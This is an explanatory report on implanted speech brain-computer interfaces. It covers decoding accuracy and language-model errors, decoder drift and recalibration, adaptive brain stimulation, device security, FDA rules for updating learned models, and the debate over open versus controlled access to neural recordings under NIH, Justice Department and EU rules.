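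The second is cooperation at the moment of decoding. Kunz and colleagues have some evidence on this, although they were not testing resistance. They asked T12 to remember sequences of arrows either in words or as a picture, and in the second case to suppress any inner speech about directions. She recalled every sequence correctly both ways, but the classifiers decoded all three positions less well when she used pictures. People can apparently keep some things out of the speech motor cortex by thinking about them differently. But T12 was willing, had time to practise, and knew exactly what to hide. When nobody gave her a strategy, her brain activity suggested that she was using words.

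Nita Farahany of Duke University also objected to the two safeguards on these grounds. She told Hamilton (2025), in *Brain implants that decode a person's inner voice may threaten privacy*, that both assume more control over thinking than people may have, and gave the counting task as an example. That task also casts doubt on counting as a defence, since T15's and T16's silent counting was partly decodable. Counting might still drown out other thoughts, but a person would have to keep it up for as long as the device was recording, and would need to know that somebody was trying to decode their thoughts.

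Volunteers also cannot resist the decoding of a session that is already in a public archive, because they cannot go back and think differently. Lavazza points out that neural monitoring could also become less voluntary, for instance if employers began to expect it for tracking fatigue or attention.

A direct test of whether users can block decoding would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask a volunteer to hold a secret number in mind, then measure how often a decoder finds it when the volunteer tries to resist and when they don't. Until someone does this with implanted electrodes, the claim that users can block decoding rests mainly on the scanner study, which used a different signal from a different part of the brain.

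## Errors, drift and security of learned models in implanted devices

Even if it never reveals a private thought, a decoder can harm its user by getting words wrong, failing when the person needs to call for help or, in a stimulator, delivering the wrong current.

### How many words come out wrong

T15's results are the best published for a speech implant. Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that his decoder sustained 97.5% accuracy for 8.4 months after surgery. He used it for more than 248 hours of conversation, at about 32 words a minute. At that speed, an error rate of 2.5% gives

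$$32 \times 60 \times 0.025 = 48 \text{ wrong words per hour of continuous speech}$$

A word accuracy of 97.5% is respectable, since people reading aloud get 1–2% of words wrong and phone dictation gets about 5% wrong. But that figure comes from sentences T15 copied from a screen. In conversation, Card and colleagues could establish what he had meant for 925 of 1,189 sentences, partly by asking him, and found 3.7% of the words in those sentences wrong.

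By the later study of his home use, T15 had largely stopped making sound and instead mouthed the words, which was faster and less tiring but produced more errors.

| Setting | Words a minute | Words wrong | Wrong words per hour of continuous speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentences, first 8 months | 32 | 2.5% | 48 |
| Conversation, first 8 months | 32 | 3.7% | 71 |
| Copied sentences aloud, later | 31 | under 1% | under 18 |
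| Copied sentences mouthed silently, later | 50 | 3.5% | 104 |
| Everyday home use, estimated | 56 | at least 5.7% | at least 190 |

The last row is an estimate because nobody knows exactly what T15 meant to say at home. He rated his own sentences, and Card and colleagues report that 53.3% of 183,060 were completely correct. The sentences averaged 10.7 words. If every word had the same independent chance *e* of being wrong, then (1 − *e*)<sup>10.7</sup> = 0.533, so *e* is 5.7%. The true rate was probably higher, because real errors cluster in some sentences and leave more of the others fully correct.

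T15 corrected another 12.9% of the sentences himself. He rated 26.1% "mostly correct", meaning that at least two-thirds of the words were right, and the remaining 7.7% were wrong. So about 62,000 sentences kept at least one mistake. One "mostly correct" sentence reads "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A listener might find it odd but could not tell which words he had intended.

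Other people's implants make far more errors. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* lists a surface-grid system that reached 78 words a minute but got 25% of them wrong, or about 1,170 errors an hour in continuous use.

### Fluent sentences the person did not intend

Language models remove most of a decoder's errors, and they also make some of the remaining ones hard to spot. A typical decoder gives each candidate sentence *W* a score with two parts:

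$$\text{score}(W) = \log p_{\text{neural}}(W) + \alpha \log p_{\text{language}}(W)$$

The first part measures how well the sentence fits the brain signals, the second measures how common such a sentence is in ordinary text, and α sets the weight of the second. For example, a user might try to say "don't call my sister". The signals fit that sentence 3 times as well as "call my sister", but the language model gives the version without "don't" 20 times the probability. With α at 1, the wrong sentence wins by 20 to 3, and the system would report 87% confidence in it. If the signals had fit the intended sentence 100 times as well, it would have won by 5 to 1.

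The danger is therefore greatest when the signal is weak and the message is unusual. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* says an interface must keep unlikely options available for names, negation and unusual expressions. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) found the same dependence on signal strength in recordings from outside the head, where decoding worked best when the language model had more weight for imagined speech than for heard speech. It also found that a language model helps less when it builds on its own earlier guesses, because its mistakes carry forward. The study covered only 13 trained musicians and two poems. But T15's system has fed his recently decoded sentences to its language model since day 361 after surgery, so a wrong sentence could bias the next one in the same way.

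Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, show why flagging sentences in which the decoder has low confidence can fail as a remedy. Their decoder, again using recordings from outside the head, picked which of 1,464 speech segments a person was hearing. Adding context from the preceding seconds raised accuracy from 44% to 59%. For the cases the decoder had got wrong without context, they measured confidence as the gap between the two highest scores.

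When the right answer initially ranked second or third, cases that context corrected had a larger gap in 70% of comparisons with cases it left wrong. When the right answer initially ranked between 21st and 50th, this figure fell to 39%, so the remaining errors tended to look more certain than the corrected cases. In nearly half of all remaining errors, the right answer had initially ranked below 20th.

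This happens because the decoder adds a neural score and a contextual score. When the correct answer starts far behind, most of the boost from context goes to closing the gap, whereas context can put one wrong answer well ahead of another. The same should happen in any decoder that adds the two scores, as those in speech implants commonly do, though nobody has yet tested this on implanted recordings. Zhang and Liu instead keep the scores separate and estimate confidence from both. Their decoder could then answer 74.5% of the time instead of 56.7%, while the set of answers it offered contained the right one 92% of the time.

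No one knows how often such substitutions cause harm in daily life. He and colleagues say that measuring this will take prospective studies with several users.

### Who answers for a decoded sentence

Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, distinguish responsibility for a sentence from ownership of it. A person is responsible for a sentence to the extent that they played a morally relevant part in causing it. They own it if its content represents them well enough that they endorse it. Someone could cause a sentence they would never endorse, or endorse a phrase that the language model supplied.

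Comparing the output with the user's intention does not always settle whether the output is the user's own, either. Maslen and Rainey note that speakers often begin with what they call a hazy intention, such as to agree or to object, and find the words as they go. In much of conversation, the person never had a complete sentence in mind to compare with the one on the screen.

Sankaran and colleagues are less worried about language models in general. They compare present systems to autocorrect and argue that the model adds to users' control as long as it brings the output closer to what they meant. They are more concerned about autocomplete, which gives up some control for speed by proposing words the user has not yet attempted. They would let users choose the balance, since legal testimony needs more certainty than small talk. Their argument holds for the average sentence but is less reassuring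 in the case of the missing "don't", where the correction reverses the meaning.

*Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* asks whether a decoder's designer should share the blame when a wrong prediction causes harm. It adds that with children it may be hard to tell whether the user meant a harmful message or a software error produced it.

A workable rule would base responsibility on whether the user could check the output before the device spoke it. A user who has read and confirmed a sentence should answer for it as for any other remark. If the device speaks before the user can check, the maker and the clinical team should carry more of the responsibility, and nobody should treat the output as testimony or medical consent. Settling a dispute would also require a record of what the decoder produced and what the user confirmed. Keeping that record conflicts with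 privacy. T15's privacy mode saves nothing, so he has no evidence if somebody misquotes him.

### Confirming and correcting

Sankaran and colleagues describe three ways to correct a sentence. The system can offer the next most likely candidates, let the user spell a word, or let them repeat the phrase and combine the evidence from both attempts. The attempted hand movement they proposed as a switch for decoding could also confirm important messages. A device that turns brain activity straight into sound leaves no time for any of this, so the user has to say something else to correct a mistake.

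T15's team built most of these tools. According to Card and colleagues, he could choose among the five most likely sentences from day 227 after surgery and replace single words from day 462. The team added insertion and deletion on day 505, and a full on-screen keyboard for text such as web addresses on day 565. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (2026) describes an interface designed over a long period with one user, built on a shared software core so that others can adapt it.

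With these tools, T15 fixed only about 28% of the sentences that came out wrong at home. He estimates that when he opens the correction screen, he gets the sentence completely right 30–40% of the time. Sentences of about three words or fewer fail more often because the language model has less context, and people use short sentences when they are in a hurry. A few times a week, T15 turns off the rating step, sometimes to speak quickly in an emergency, when an error could matter most.

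Correction also takes time. After T15 stops speaking, the system takes a median of 1.8 seconds to finalize a sentence, and about 5 seconds for one of 20 words or more. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* notes that commands to approve or veto an utterance add to the delay, which affects how far users can regard the speech as their own. In most conversation, a quick way to withdraw a sentence is probably more useful than approving every one, but decisions about medical care, money or law justify the delay of approval.

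### Drift and recalibration

A decoder learns a fixed relation between signals and words, but the signals keep changing. The causes include scarring, small movements of the brain, failing electrodes, fatigue, medication, mood and changes of technique, such as T15's switch to silent speech.

The change has been slow in T15. Card and colleagues summarised each day's speech activity as a list of numbers, one per electrode, and compared days by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one. On three of his four arrays, the average similarity stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. The fourth array responded little to speech. Tests on saved data from the first eight months suggested that his decoder could stay accurate for at least 20 days without new training data.

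The simplest policy is to freeze the decoder. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (Luo, Angrick and colleagues, 2023) reports doing this for a man with ALS who had electrodes on the surface of his brain. The fixed decoder recognised six spoken commands with a median accuracy of 90.59% over three months without recalibration. Six commands are much easier to tell apart than 125,000 words, so the result supports freezing for simple controls only.

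The second policy is scheduled recalibration, in which the user copies sentences whose text the system already knows. In the first study, T15 took about seven and a half minutes to recalibrate with 20 sentences. During 29 sessions of purely personal use, he asked for recalibration three times.

The third is a decoder that updates itself in the background, as T15's now does:

1. After five or six new sentences, the software creates a set of adjustments for that day.
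2. It assigns each new sentence at random, two-thirds to training and one-third to a test set.
3. It trains in short bursts on a mix of that day's sentences and sentences from three earlier days, so that the network does not forget older patterns.
4. It keeps the updated network only if the test results improve.

This saves the user effort. T15 now starts each day by copying 0 to 20 sentences, as he chooses. The weakness is that if he mistakenly marks a wrong sentence as correct, the error can enter both the training and test sets. He says he presses the wrong button for less than 1% of sentences.

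The risk grows if a system labels its own data. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe decoders that retrain on their own most confident outputs, so the user doesn't have to rate them. If added context makes errors look certain, as Zhang and Liu's result suggests, such a decoder could train itself on the language model's predictions instead of the user's speech. Khajehnejad and colleagues also warn that the user and decoder can each keep adjusting to the other's last change. They favour cautious updates that take uncertainty into account.

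The code that updates a model can also have ordinary bugs. On day 412, T15's team fixed a major bug in the background recalibration, and his accuracy at home rose immediately. By then he had been using the system independently for more than four months.

Recalibration cannot recover a lost signal. The participant in Utrecht, who called her caregivers by attempting to tap her fingers, used her implant for years as she lost her eye movements to ALS. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that control eventually became unreliable although the device showed no technical fault. Her signals had weakened and scans showed that her brain was shrinking, so ALS was the most likely cause. People with ALS need to know before surgery that this can happen.

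### Implants that stimulate

Most deep brain stimulators deliver constant current, so a person with Parkinson's disease may get too much when medication is working and too little when it wears off. Excess can cause dyskinesia (involuntary movements), while too little lets slowness and stiffness return. Adaptive stimulation tries to follow the need. A common version measures the power *b* of one brain rhythm and adjusts the current *u* between two thresholds:

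$$u_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(u_t + \Delta,\; u_{\max}) & \text{if } b_t > \theta_{\text{high}} \\ \max(u_t - \Delta,\; u_{\min}) & \text{if } b_t < \theta_{\text{low}} \\ u_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The limits *u*<sub>min</sub> and *u*<sub>max</sub> are the main safeguard. If movement or electrical noise corrupts the reading, the current still stays within a range the clinician has tested on that patient.

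Choosing the brain rhythm that controls adaptive stimulation is difficult. *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Wong, Mayberg and colleagues, 2023) describes early work with five patients. The usual marker, activity between 13 and 30 Hz in a deep target called the subthalamic nucleus, did not track symptoms in every patient, and stimulation changed the signals meant to control it. The researchers searched each patient's recordings for a better marker. One patient's was near 12 Hz, and in a double-blind comparison with four weeks on each setting, adaptive stimulation gave that patient more time with good movement. Another's was at 65 Hz on the brain's surface, and adaptive stimulation reduced both dyskinesia and slowness.

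In the group's blinded randomised trial of four people, published by Carina Oehrn, Stephanie Cernera and colleagues in 2024, adaptive stimulation roughly halved the time participants spent with their most troublesome symptom. The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive system in February 2025, following a larger multicentre trial, ADAPT-PD. Participants in ADAPT-PD were already stable on constant stimulation, so the trial is weaker evidence for patients whose constant stimulation works badly.

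Responsive stimulation for epilepsy has a longer record. NeuroPace's implant monitors brain activity for patterns that a doctor has selected for the patient and responds with brief pulses. In its pivotal trial, which Martha Morrell reported in 2011, 191 people received the implant and were randomly assigned to have stimulation on or off. Seizures fell by 37.9% with stimulation and by 17.3% without it. After nine years the median reduction was 75%, but by then there was no comparison group, and patients who did badly were more likely to have left. Patients usually don't notice the pulses, so a false alarm does little harm, but a missed pattern may lead to a seizure.

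Neither of these approved devices runs anything like T15's speech decoder:

| System | What turns signals into action | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive stimulator for epilepsy | Detection settings chosen by a doctor | At clinic visits |
| Adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease | Thresholds on a brain rhythm | At clinic visits |
| Utrecht communication implant | A threshold held for a set time | When the team adjusts it |
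| Luo and colleagues' six commands | Learned model, then frozen | Not during the three months |
| T15's cursor | Learned network | Offline retraining, with fresh signal statistics each day |
| T15's speech | Learned network and language models | Continuously, in the background |

Machine learning has been used in brain stimulation mostly to set up devices. Wong and colleagues describe software that searches for good tremor settings within safety limits and does about as well as expert clinicians. Psychiatric uses will be harder to make safe, because training a model requires a record of when the patient felt worse. In work on obsessive-compulsive disorder, researchers have used laughter and talkativeness as proxies for hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood that stimulation can cause. A controller trained on those signs might turn the current down when a patient is simply enjoying a conversation.

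### Security

Engineers divide security into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody can alter data or commands without permission) and availability (the system works when needed).

| Property | What its loss could mean | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Somebody copies recordings or private conversations | Encryption, decoding on a local computer, short retention |
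| Integrity | False words in the user's voice, or altered stimulation | Signed software updates, proof of device identity, hard limits on current |
| Availability | The user cannot speak or call for help | Restrictions on which programs may run, tested backups, a second way to call |

Bagley and colleagues argue that security research lags well behind implanted devices. Much of their evidence comes from other electronics, including network equipment altered in transit, so it shows what kinds of attack are possible but not how often they happen to implants. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay, is a clear threat to availability. They cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks across all sectors in the first nine months of 2025.

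Their advice to plan for better decoders also applies to encryption. Somebody could store encrypted recordings today and read them once quantum computers can break the encryption. They recommend newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum attacks.

Attacks on a device's integrity are the security threat most specific to implants. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* describes how an outsider who took over a device could produce speech unrelated to the user's brain activity, or release speech the user meant to withhold. It also lists remote programming by physicians as a possible source of unwanted speech, so access by authorised staff needs to be limited and logged too. If a decoder keeps learning, the team should also store earlier versions, because corrupted training data would otherwise continue to affect the model after the attack ended.

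T15's arrays connect by cables through the skin, which rules out radio access to the implant but keeps him connected to a cart of computers. A fully implanted wireless device lets the user move freely and leaves no opening in the skin, but someone must secure its radio link for as long as the implant works. Restricting access too tightly is also risky, because an emergency doctor may need to switch a stimulator off.

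The availability of these devices deserves more attention than it gets. For 11 months, the Utrecht participant used her implant 20 to 24 hours a day, mainly to call a caregiver, sometimes because her airway needed suctioning. Any outage, including one caused by a failed update or the withdrawal of support after a trial, would have been a medical emergency for her. A speech implant should therefore have a simple call signal that works without the language model or an internet connection.

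Since 2023, US law has required companies that seek to market a connectable medical device to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The law does not cover exemptions for trials, and nearly all speech implants are in trials.

### Changing a model after approval

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's agreement before it makes a change that could affect the safety or effectiveness of an approved implant. For a decoder that changes every day, that would be unworkable. Congress gave the agency a way round this in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes in its original application, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, it can make them without applying again. Under the agency's guidance for AI software, a plan has three parts. Applied to a decoder like T15's, they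 might look like this:

- **Description of modifications:** the software will adjust its daily settings using sentences the user has confirmed. It will not change the vocabulary or start decoding silent speech.
- **Modification protocol:** each update must pass a test on sentences it has not trained on, and the previous version must stay available.
- **Impact assessment:** the main risk is that wrong labels degrade the decoder, and the protocol limits this by including older sentences in the test.

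The guidance allows automatic and patient-specific updates, both of which a speech decoder needs. Khajehnejad and colleagues still consider it unresolved how continual learning fits with regulated change, and expect early products to use locked versions with explicit recalibration. Small declines in accuracy are hard to detect, which supports their caution. To detect a rise in word errors from 2.5% to 3.5% with 80% power, a team could need about 3,600 test words for each version, if errors are independent. At T15's early pace, that is nearly two hours of speech, too much to ask of a tired person every morning. Regulators will have to judge the updating procedure over months and use daily tests only to catch large failures.

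Trials run under looser rules. A sponsor needs the FDA's approval for significant changes to an experimental device, but can make smaller developmental changes without it if it notifies the agency within five working days. T15's team replaced his whole phoneme network around day 600 without a formal repeated comparison of the old and new designs. They saw no drop in performance, and T15 noticed an improvement. This approach is reasonable in research with one willing participant and engineers on call, but it would provide weak evidence for a product with thousands of users.

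### Gaps in the safety record

The physical safety record is encouraging but short. T15 had no study-related serious adverse events in his first eight months. BrainGate's 2023 interim safety report covered 14 participants and 12,203 days of implantation. The participants had 68 device-related adverse events, mostly skin irritation around the connector. Six of the 68 were serious, or about one for every five and a half years of implantation. No participant had an infection inside the skull or needed the device removed for safety reasons.

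Such rates are hard to compare between devices. Tu's 2026 review of implants in the cortex, on its surface and in blood vessels finds that studies have few participants and sometimes count the same people twice. Studies also differ in whether they report events per person or per day. A reader needs both figures, because six serious events among 14 people sounds alarming while six in 12,203 days sounds mild. Even if a complication had never occurred in 150 recipients worldwide, its true risk could be as high as 2%.

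Tu proposes a small set of measurements for every study to collect, extra ones for each type of implant, and an agreed procedure for confirming suspected problems and deciding whether the device caused them. The scheme has not yet had a multi-centre trial. Tu usefully counts the loss of a function that the participant has come to depend on as a safety matter, alongside bleeding and infection. A registry built on that principle could also record decoder failures, such as a day without speech or a wrong word that led a carer to give the wrong treatment.

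## Open versus restricted access to shared recordings

Anyone can download T15's prompted sentences from Dryad without giving a name. His research team decided what the files contain, but it cannot control who opens them or how people use them. Stricter sharing gives a team some of that control but makes the data harder to use. Research teams have mostly decided for themselves how openly to share, but in December 2025 NIH proposed making controlled access the default for nearly all the human data it funds.

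### Four ways to give access

| Access model | What the user does | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nothing | Nothing, so protection depends on what the team left out | Little, though the team has to withhold anything sensitive |
| Registration | Creates an account and accepts terms | Very little, but the archive can tell users about corrections and withdrawals | A few minutes |
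| Controlled access | Proves who they are and describes the project, which a reviewer approves or refuses | Anonymous use, and projects the participant ruled out | Reviewers' time, delays, and the exclusion of amateurs who have no institution to vouch for them |
| Secure server | Passes a review, then analyses the data on the archive's computers | Copying the files or matching them with outside data | Computing power, limits on software, and checks on everything that leaves |

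One rough way to compare these models is to split the expected harm from a release into four factors:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times a \times s \times h$$

The expected harm from sharing a recording depends on how many people can get the file, what share of them try to misuse it, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. De-identification makes success less likely, withholding private conversations limits the damage, and access controls reduce both the number of people who can get the file and the share who try to misuse it. *Ten quick tips for protecting health data* describes the trade-off between de-identification and access controls. Public files need heavy de-identification because little else protects them, while an agreement between institutions can provide part of the protection for data they share privately.

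Nobody has measured these factors for implanted recordings, but the formula shows why implant volunteers are a special case. De-identification does little to lower *s* for someone as well known as T15, so his team can only limit who gets the files and what those files contain.

Under controlled access, the archive has to trust approved users to keep to the agreement once they have downloaded a file. Having users analyze the recordings on a secure server instead solves that problem but suits decoder research badly, because the archive would have to supply the large memory that the standard speech decoder needs.

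### What NIH proposed

In the draft Controlled-Access Data Policy, NIH (2025) lists 11 types of human data that researchers must protect from collection onwards:

- covered personal identifiers, such as a name linked to a health record
- precise geolocation
- biometric identifiers
- genomic, epigenomic, proteomic and transcriptomic data (four types, covering DNA, the chemical marks that regulate it, proteins and RNA)
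- personal health data
- personal financial data
- individual-level clinical trial data
- images of the face or head

An archive that shares any of these must meet at least four requirements:

1. It reviews each request before releasing data.
2. It authenticates the requester's identity.
3. It restricts sharing with "countries of concern", a list that the Department of Justice maintains.
4. It follows a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171, which the US government wrote for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information.

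NIH adds that registration alone doesn't count as controlled access, so Dryad, DANDI and OpenNeuro would not qualify under their current access rules. DABI's private datasets might meet the first requirement because their owners approve requests, but DABI would still have to meet the other three.

The draft makes two exceptions that allow researchers to share openly. The first applies if federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises it. The second requires both consent that explicitly mentions open sharing without controls and a subsequent finding by the institution that the release poses "very low risk". Jwa and colleagues explain that under NIH's earlier guidance, either suitable consent or an institution's finding of low risk was normally enough.

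Data shared before the policy takes effect can stay where they are, although NIH wants somebody to assess the risk. T12's and T15's sentences could therefore remain on Dryad. Recordings that a laboratory had collected but not yet shared would come under the new rules. If the original consent form did not mention open sharing and the volunteer has since died, controlled access would usually be the only way to share the recordings.

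Public comment closed on 18 March 2026. No final policy had appeared by early December.

### How the draft would reach implanted recordings

NIH's list does not name neural recordings, but two of its data types would cover most of them. The first is individual-level clinical trial data, which NIH defines as "detailed data collected from each participant during a clinical trial", excluding summary results. BrainGate2 is a clinical trial, so all of its recordings would qualify, even harmless ones. The first T15 release would also qualify, although it contained no brain signals.

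The second type, personal health data, covers information about a person's past, present or future physical or mental condition, including test results. A recording that doctors made to find where a patient's seizures start is plainly a test result. A recording of a memory task through the same electrodes is less obviously health data, but the file would normally state that the patient has epilepsy, which is health information.

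Scans that show where the electrodes lie would count as images of the head. Recordings of participant T15's voice would count as biometric identifiers only if someone enrolled them in a voice recognition system. Even if neural signals fit none of the 11 types, NIH asks institutions to consider controls for other data from people whose unusual attributes make them easier to identify, and almost every implant volunteer has such attributes.

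The exception for open sharing is hard to apply to someone like T15, who agreed to publication in the public domain. NIH does not define "very low risk". If it means the risk that somebody will identify him, his institution could not approve a release, even with his consent. If it means the risk that a release will harm him, recordings of prompted sentences might qualify.

The draft covers only NIH-supported research. A company that pays for its own implant trial could publish or sell its recordings without meeting any of these requirements.

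### The Justice Department's rule

NIH took most of its list from a Department of Justice national security regulation, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). The regulation carries out a 2024 executive order by prohibiting or restricting transactions that would give certain countries, or people tied to them, large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. It took effect on 8 April 2025 and covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to CU Anschutz's university compliance page, *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* lists it as still in force in July 2026.

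The Justice Department's rule is much narrower than NIH's draft because it applies only to data on more than a certain number of people. The law firm Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”* gives the thresholds as 100 people for genomic data, 1,000 for biometric data and 10,000 for health data. Too few people live with long-term implanted BCIs for any dataset from them to reach the health threshold, although the Temple University collection of scalp recordings could reach it, with more than 14,000 patients.

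According to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, the rule also excludes data already available to the public through unrestricted, open-access repositories, and it exempts research under a federal grant. In one of the regulation's examples, a hospital with a federal grant may give a foreign laboratory bulk genomic data that it could not otherwise hand over.

The Justice Department does not require NIH to close public archives of implanted recordings. NIH kept the department's nine data types, dropped the thresholds and added two types, clinical trial data and images of the head. Adding clinical trial data would bring in every recording from an implant trial.

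Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) that NIH's own controlled-access repositories may not comply with the Justice Department's rule, and that universities could face fines or criminal liability for contributing data to them. She asks NIH to state the legal basis if it believes the repositories are exempt. The exemption for federal grants may resolve this concern while a grant is running, but it is less clear whether it covers a later user with no federal funding.

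The country restriction would immediately affect speech research. The Shanghai group that trained decoders on T15's sentences could keep using the public copies, but it could not get a new volunteer's recordings from an archive that followed the draft.

### The case for tighter access

A public release is permanent, but methods for analysing the data keep improving, as the Brain-to-Text contests showed. Kayte Spector-Bagdady of the University of Michigan, who supports the draft, argues in her comment to NIH that a finding that data are not identifiable has "an implicit expiration date", because other datasets and better AI keep appearing. She suggests certificates of de-identification that expire after a set time, so that someone has to reassess the risk. An archive can act on a reassessment only if it still controls access to the data.

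NIH also cites security reasons, pointing to a 2023 law that requires it to consider national security when it shares genomic data and a Government Accountability Office report that recommended closer monitoring of the researchers who receive such data. A hostile government could store data for years until better tools exist. This argument is strong for the genomes of thousands of people, which reveal facts about their relatives and whole populations, but much weaker for the motor cortex signals of a few volunteers, particularly since China has many implant recipients of its own.

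Restricted access can even widen participation. Spector-Bagdady reports that researchers at poorer institutions struggle to download and store large datasets. A secure NIH server would give them both the data and the computing power, and would prevent users from linking the recordings to outside sources.

### What researchers object to

Most of the neuroscientists and research organisations that objected accept that some data need protection, but their first complaint is that the controls cover too much. Washington University points out that the definition of personal health data includes height, weight and exercise logs, so a community survey of blood pressure would need the same controls as identified medical records. The University of Pittsburgh wants the strictest controls to apply only above thresholds like the Justice Department's.

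The second is cost. NIST SP 800-171 contains 110 security requirements, and Washington University argues that they suit defence secrets rather than de-identified health data. Pittsburgh estimates that one secure computing environment built to this standard costs between $1 million and $3 million over its first five years. A project with three users would pay more than $32,000 a year. At that rate, the 466 teams in the Brain-to-Text '25 contest would together have paid about $15 million a year, and most would presumably not have entered.

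Pittsburgh's figures and Spector-Bagdady's argument are compatible because the effect on small laboratories depends on who pays for the server. Small laboratories gain computing they could not afford if NIH runs it, but they may lose access to the data if each university has to build its own. San Diego State University asked NIH to confirm that a secure environment for a single project would be enough, since the draft does not specify whether a whole campus would have to comply.

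The third complaint is that the policy would hinder replication. The consortium behind the Adolescent Brain and Cognitive Development study, a large US project that follows children as they grow up, told The Transmitter this and said the policy would burden early-career researchers most. Under controlled access, a university group could still rebuild a published speech decoder to check its error rate, but it would have to apply for the data and wait. Controlled access would also exclude independent programmers, who can now join a contest by clicking a button.

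OpenNeuro's response to NIH goes further and questions the benefit of restricting access. Its four signatories, who include the archive's founder Russell Poldrack, argue that estimates of risk should count an attacker's motives as well as what is technically possible. They think *a* in the formula above is close to zero for ordinary brain scans, because nobody gains anything by identifying a volunteer in a memory experiment. They also want evidence that controlled access reduces re-identification in practice, and they warn that universities will restrict everything if NIH doesn't define "very low risk".

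A different objection came from a former biomedical researcher who has also taken part in studies. Access controls reassure participants only if they trust whoever runs the controls. This person had withdrawn permission for research on their medical records because of the proposal, fearing that other federal agencies, including the Justice Department, could reach data in NIH-managed repositories.

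These objections are persuasive for brain scans of healthy volunteers, which make up much of what OpenNeuro holds, but weaker for implant recordings. OpenNeuro proposes a strong presumption of controlled access for datasets with rare diseases or unusual combinations of attributes, and nearly every implant trial involves both. A speech volunteer's conversations would also be valuable to an attacker, such as a blackmailer or a journalist, so *a* would not be close to zero.

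### Sorting recordings by risk

The three risk levels of Hendriks and colleagues can guide consent and also offer an alternative to a single access rule for every dataset. The level depends on how easily somebody could identify the participants and what sensitive facts the data could reveal. Identification includes linking participants to a group that could suffer harm, such as people with a stigmatised illness. The assessment of sensitive facts counts only inferences that are realistic with current science.

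The scheme grew out of a July 2023 workshop that aimed to find meaningful ways to group brain data by risk, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Summary now available for BRAIN workshop* (2023). The Initiative also records that Hendriks told a meeting the following month that uncertainty about misuse can push researchers towards rules that are too strict as well as too lenient. Several NIH staff, including the BRAIN Initiative's director, John Ngai, co-wrote the paper, which offers a graded alternative to the agency's draft.

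The placements below apply the two judgements to three kinds of implanted recording. They are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Dataset | Identifying the person | What somebody could infer | Category | Access that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted sentences from one speech volunteer | Likely, because so few people have such implants | Little from the text, but the signals can train a decoder for the same person's other recordings | Medium, or higher if the press has named the volunteer | Controlled access |
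| The same volunteer's conversations at home | Likely, and the content itself gives clues | Health, opinions, relationships, and facts about people who never consented | Higher | A secure server, or no sharing |
| Twenty minutes of a memory task from an unnamed epilepsy patient at a large hospital | Unlikely if the file gives only broad details | The diagnosis, and perhaps something about the seizures | Lower | Registration, with terms that forbid re-identification |

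The epilepsy recording would move up a category if the file covered the patient's whole hospital stay, because it would then include seizures, sleep and conversations with visitors. Under the NIH draft, all three datasets would need controlled access unless they qualified for the exception.

By this standard, T15's public sentences are more open than their risk category would suggest. Releasing them was still reasonable, because he agreed to it and other teams have used them to build better decoders. Volunteers who understand that strangers can identify them, and that later methods may extract more from their signals, have good reason to want a say in the level of access. The risk category is a sensible default, but explicit consent should be able to loosen it. NIH's draft would let the institution's judgement of risk override the participant's choice.

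A graded access scheme depends on sorting data into the right tiers. OpenNeuro proposes three tiers, based mainly on whether a scan could reveal the person's face, and would make derived measures such as statistical maps open by default. That default works for scans but would be a poor rule for implant recordings. T15's published features, for example, are derived measures, and they are what a speech decoder needs.

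When a dataset of implanted recordings falls between two access categories, it makes sense to start with the stricter one, because an archive can open a restricted dataset later but cannot recall a public one. It also makes sense to review the decision every few years, because categories go out of date as decoders improve.

### European limits on sharing

Researchers in the European Union work under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which treats health data as a special category. Kibsgaard and colleagues note that many countries have similar categories and that much neuroimaging data falls within them. To use these data, a European team needs one of the grounds listed in the law, such as explicit consent or scientific research with safeguards. The law still applies if the team replaces names with codes but holds the key that links them.

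Whether the law also binds the recipient depends on whether the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in *EDPS v SRB*, that coded data are not personal data for every recipient in every case. A laboratory with an unnamed epilepsy patient's recording might therefore fall outside the law, while one with recordings from a volunteer as well known as T15 would not. It is very hard to show that data in an open archive fall outside the law, because the team would have to consider whether anyone who might download the file could identify the person.

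Open release also conflicts with other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to withdraw consent at any time. Depositing recordings on a server in the United States counts as a transfer abroad and needs its own legal basis. *Which infrastructure can I use to share human neuroimaging data*, a survey and literature review for EU researchers, found that many available platforms do not comply with the GDPR.

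Under the European Health Data Space, the EU's new system of permits for reusing health data, permit holders will analyse the data on a secure server and may take out only results that are not personal data. This is the most restrictive of the four access models, and the EU has chosen it for a large part of its health data. The infrastructure will be publicly funded, so laboratories will not each have to build their own.

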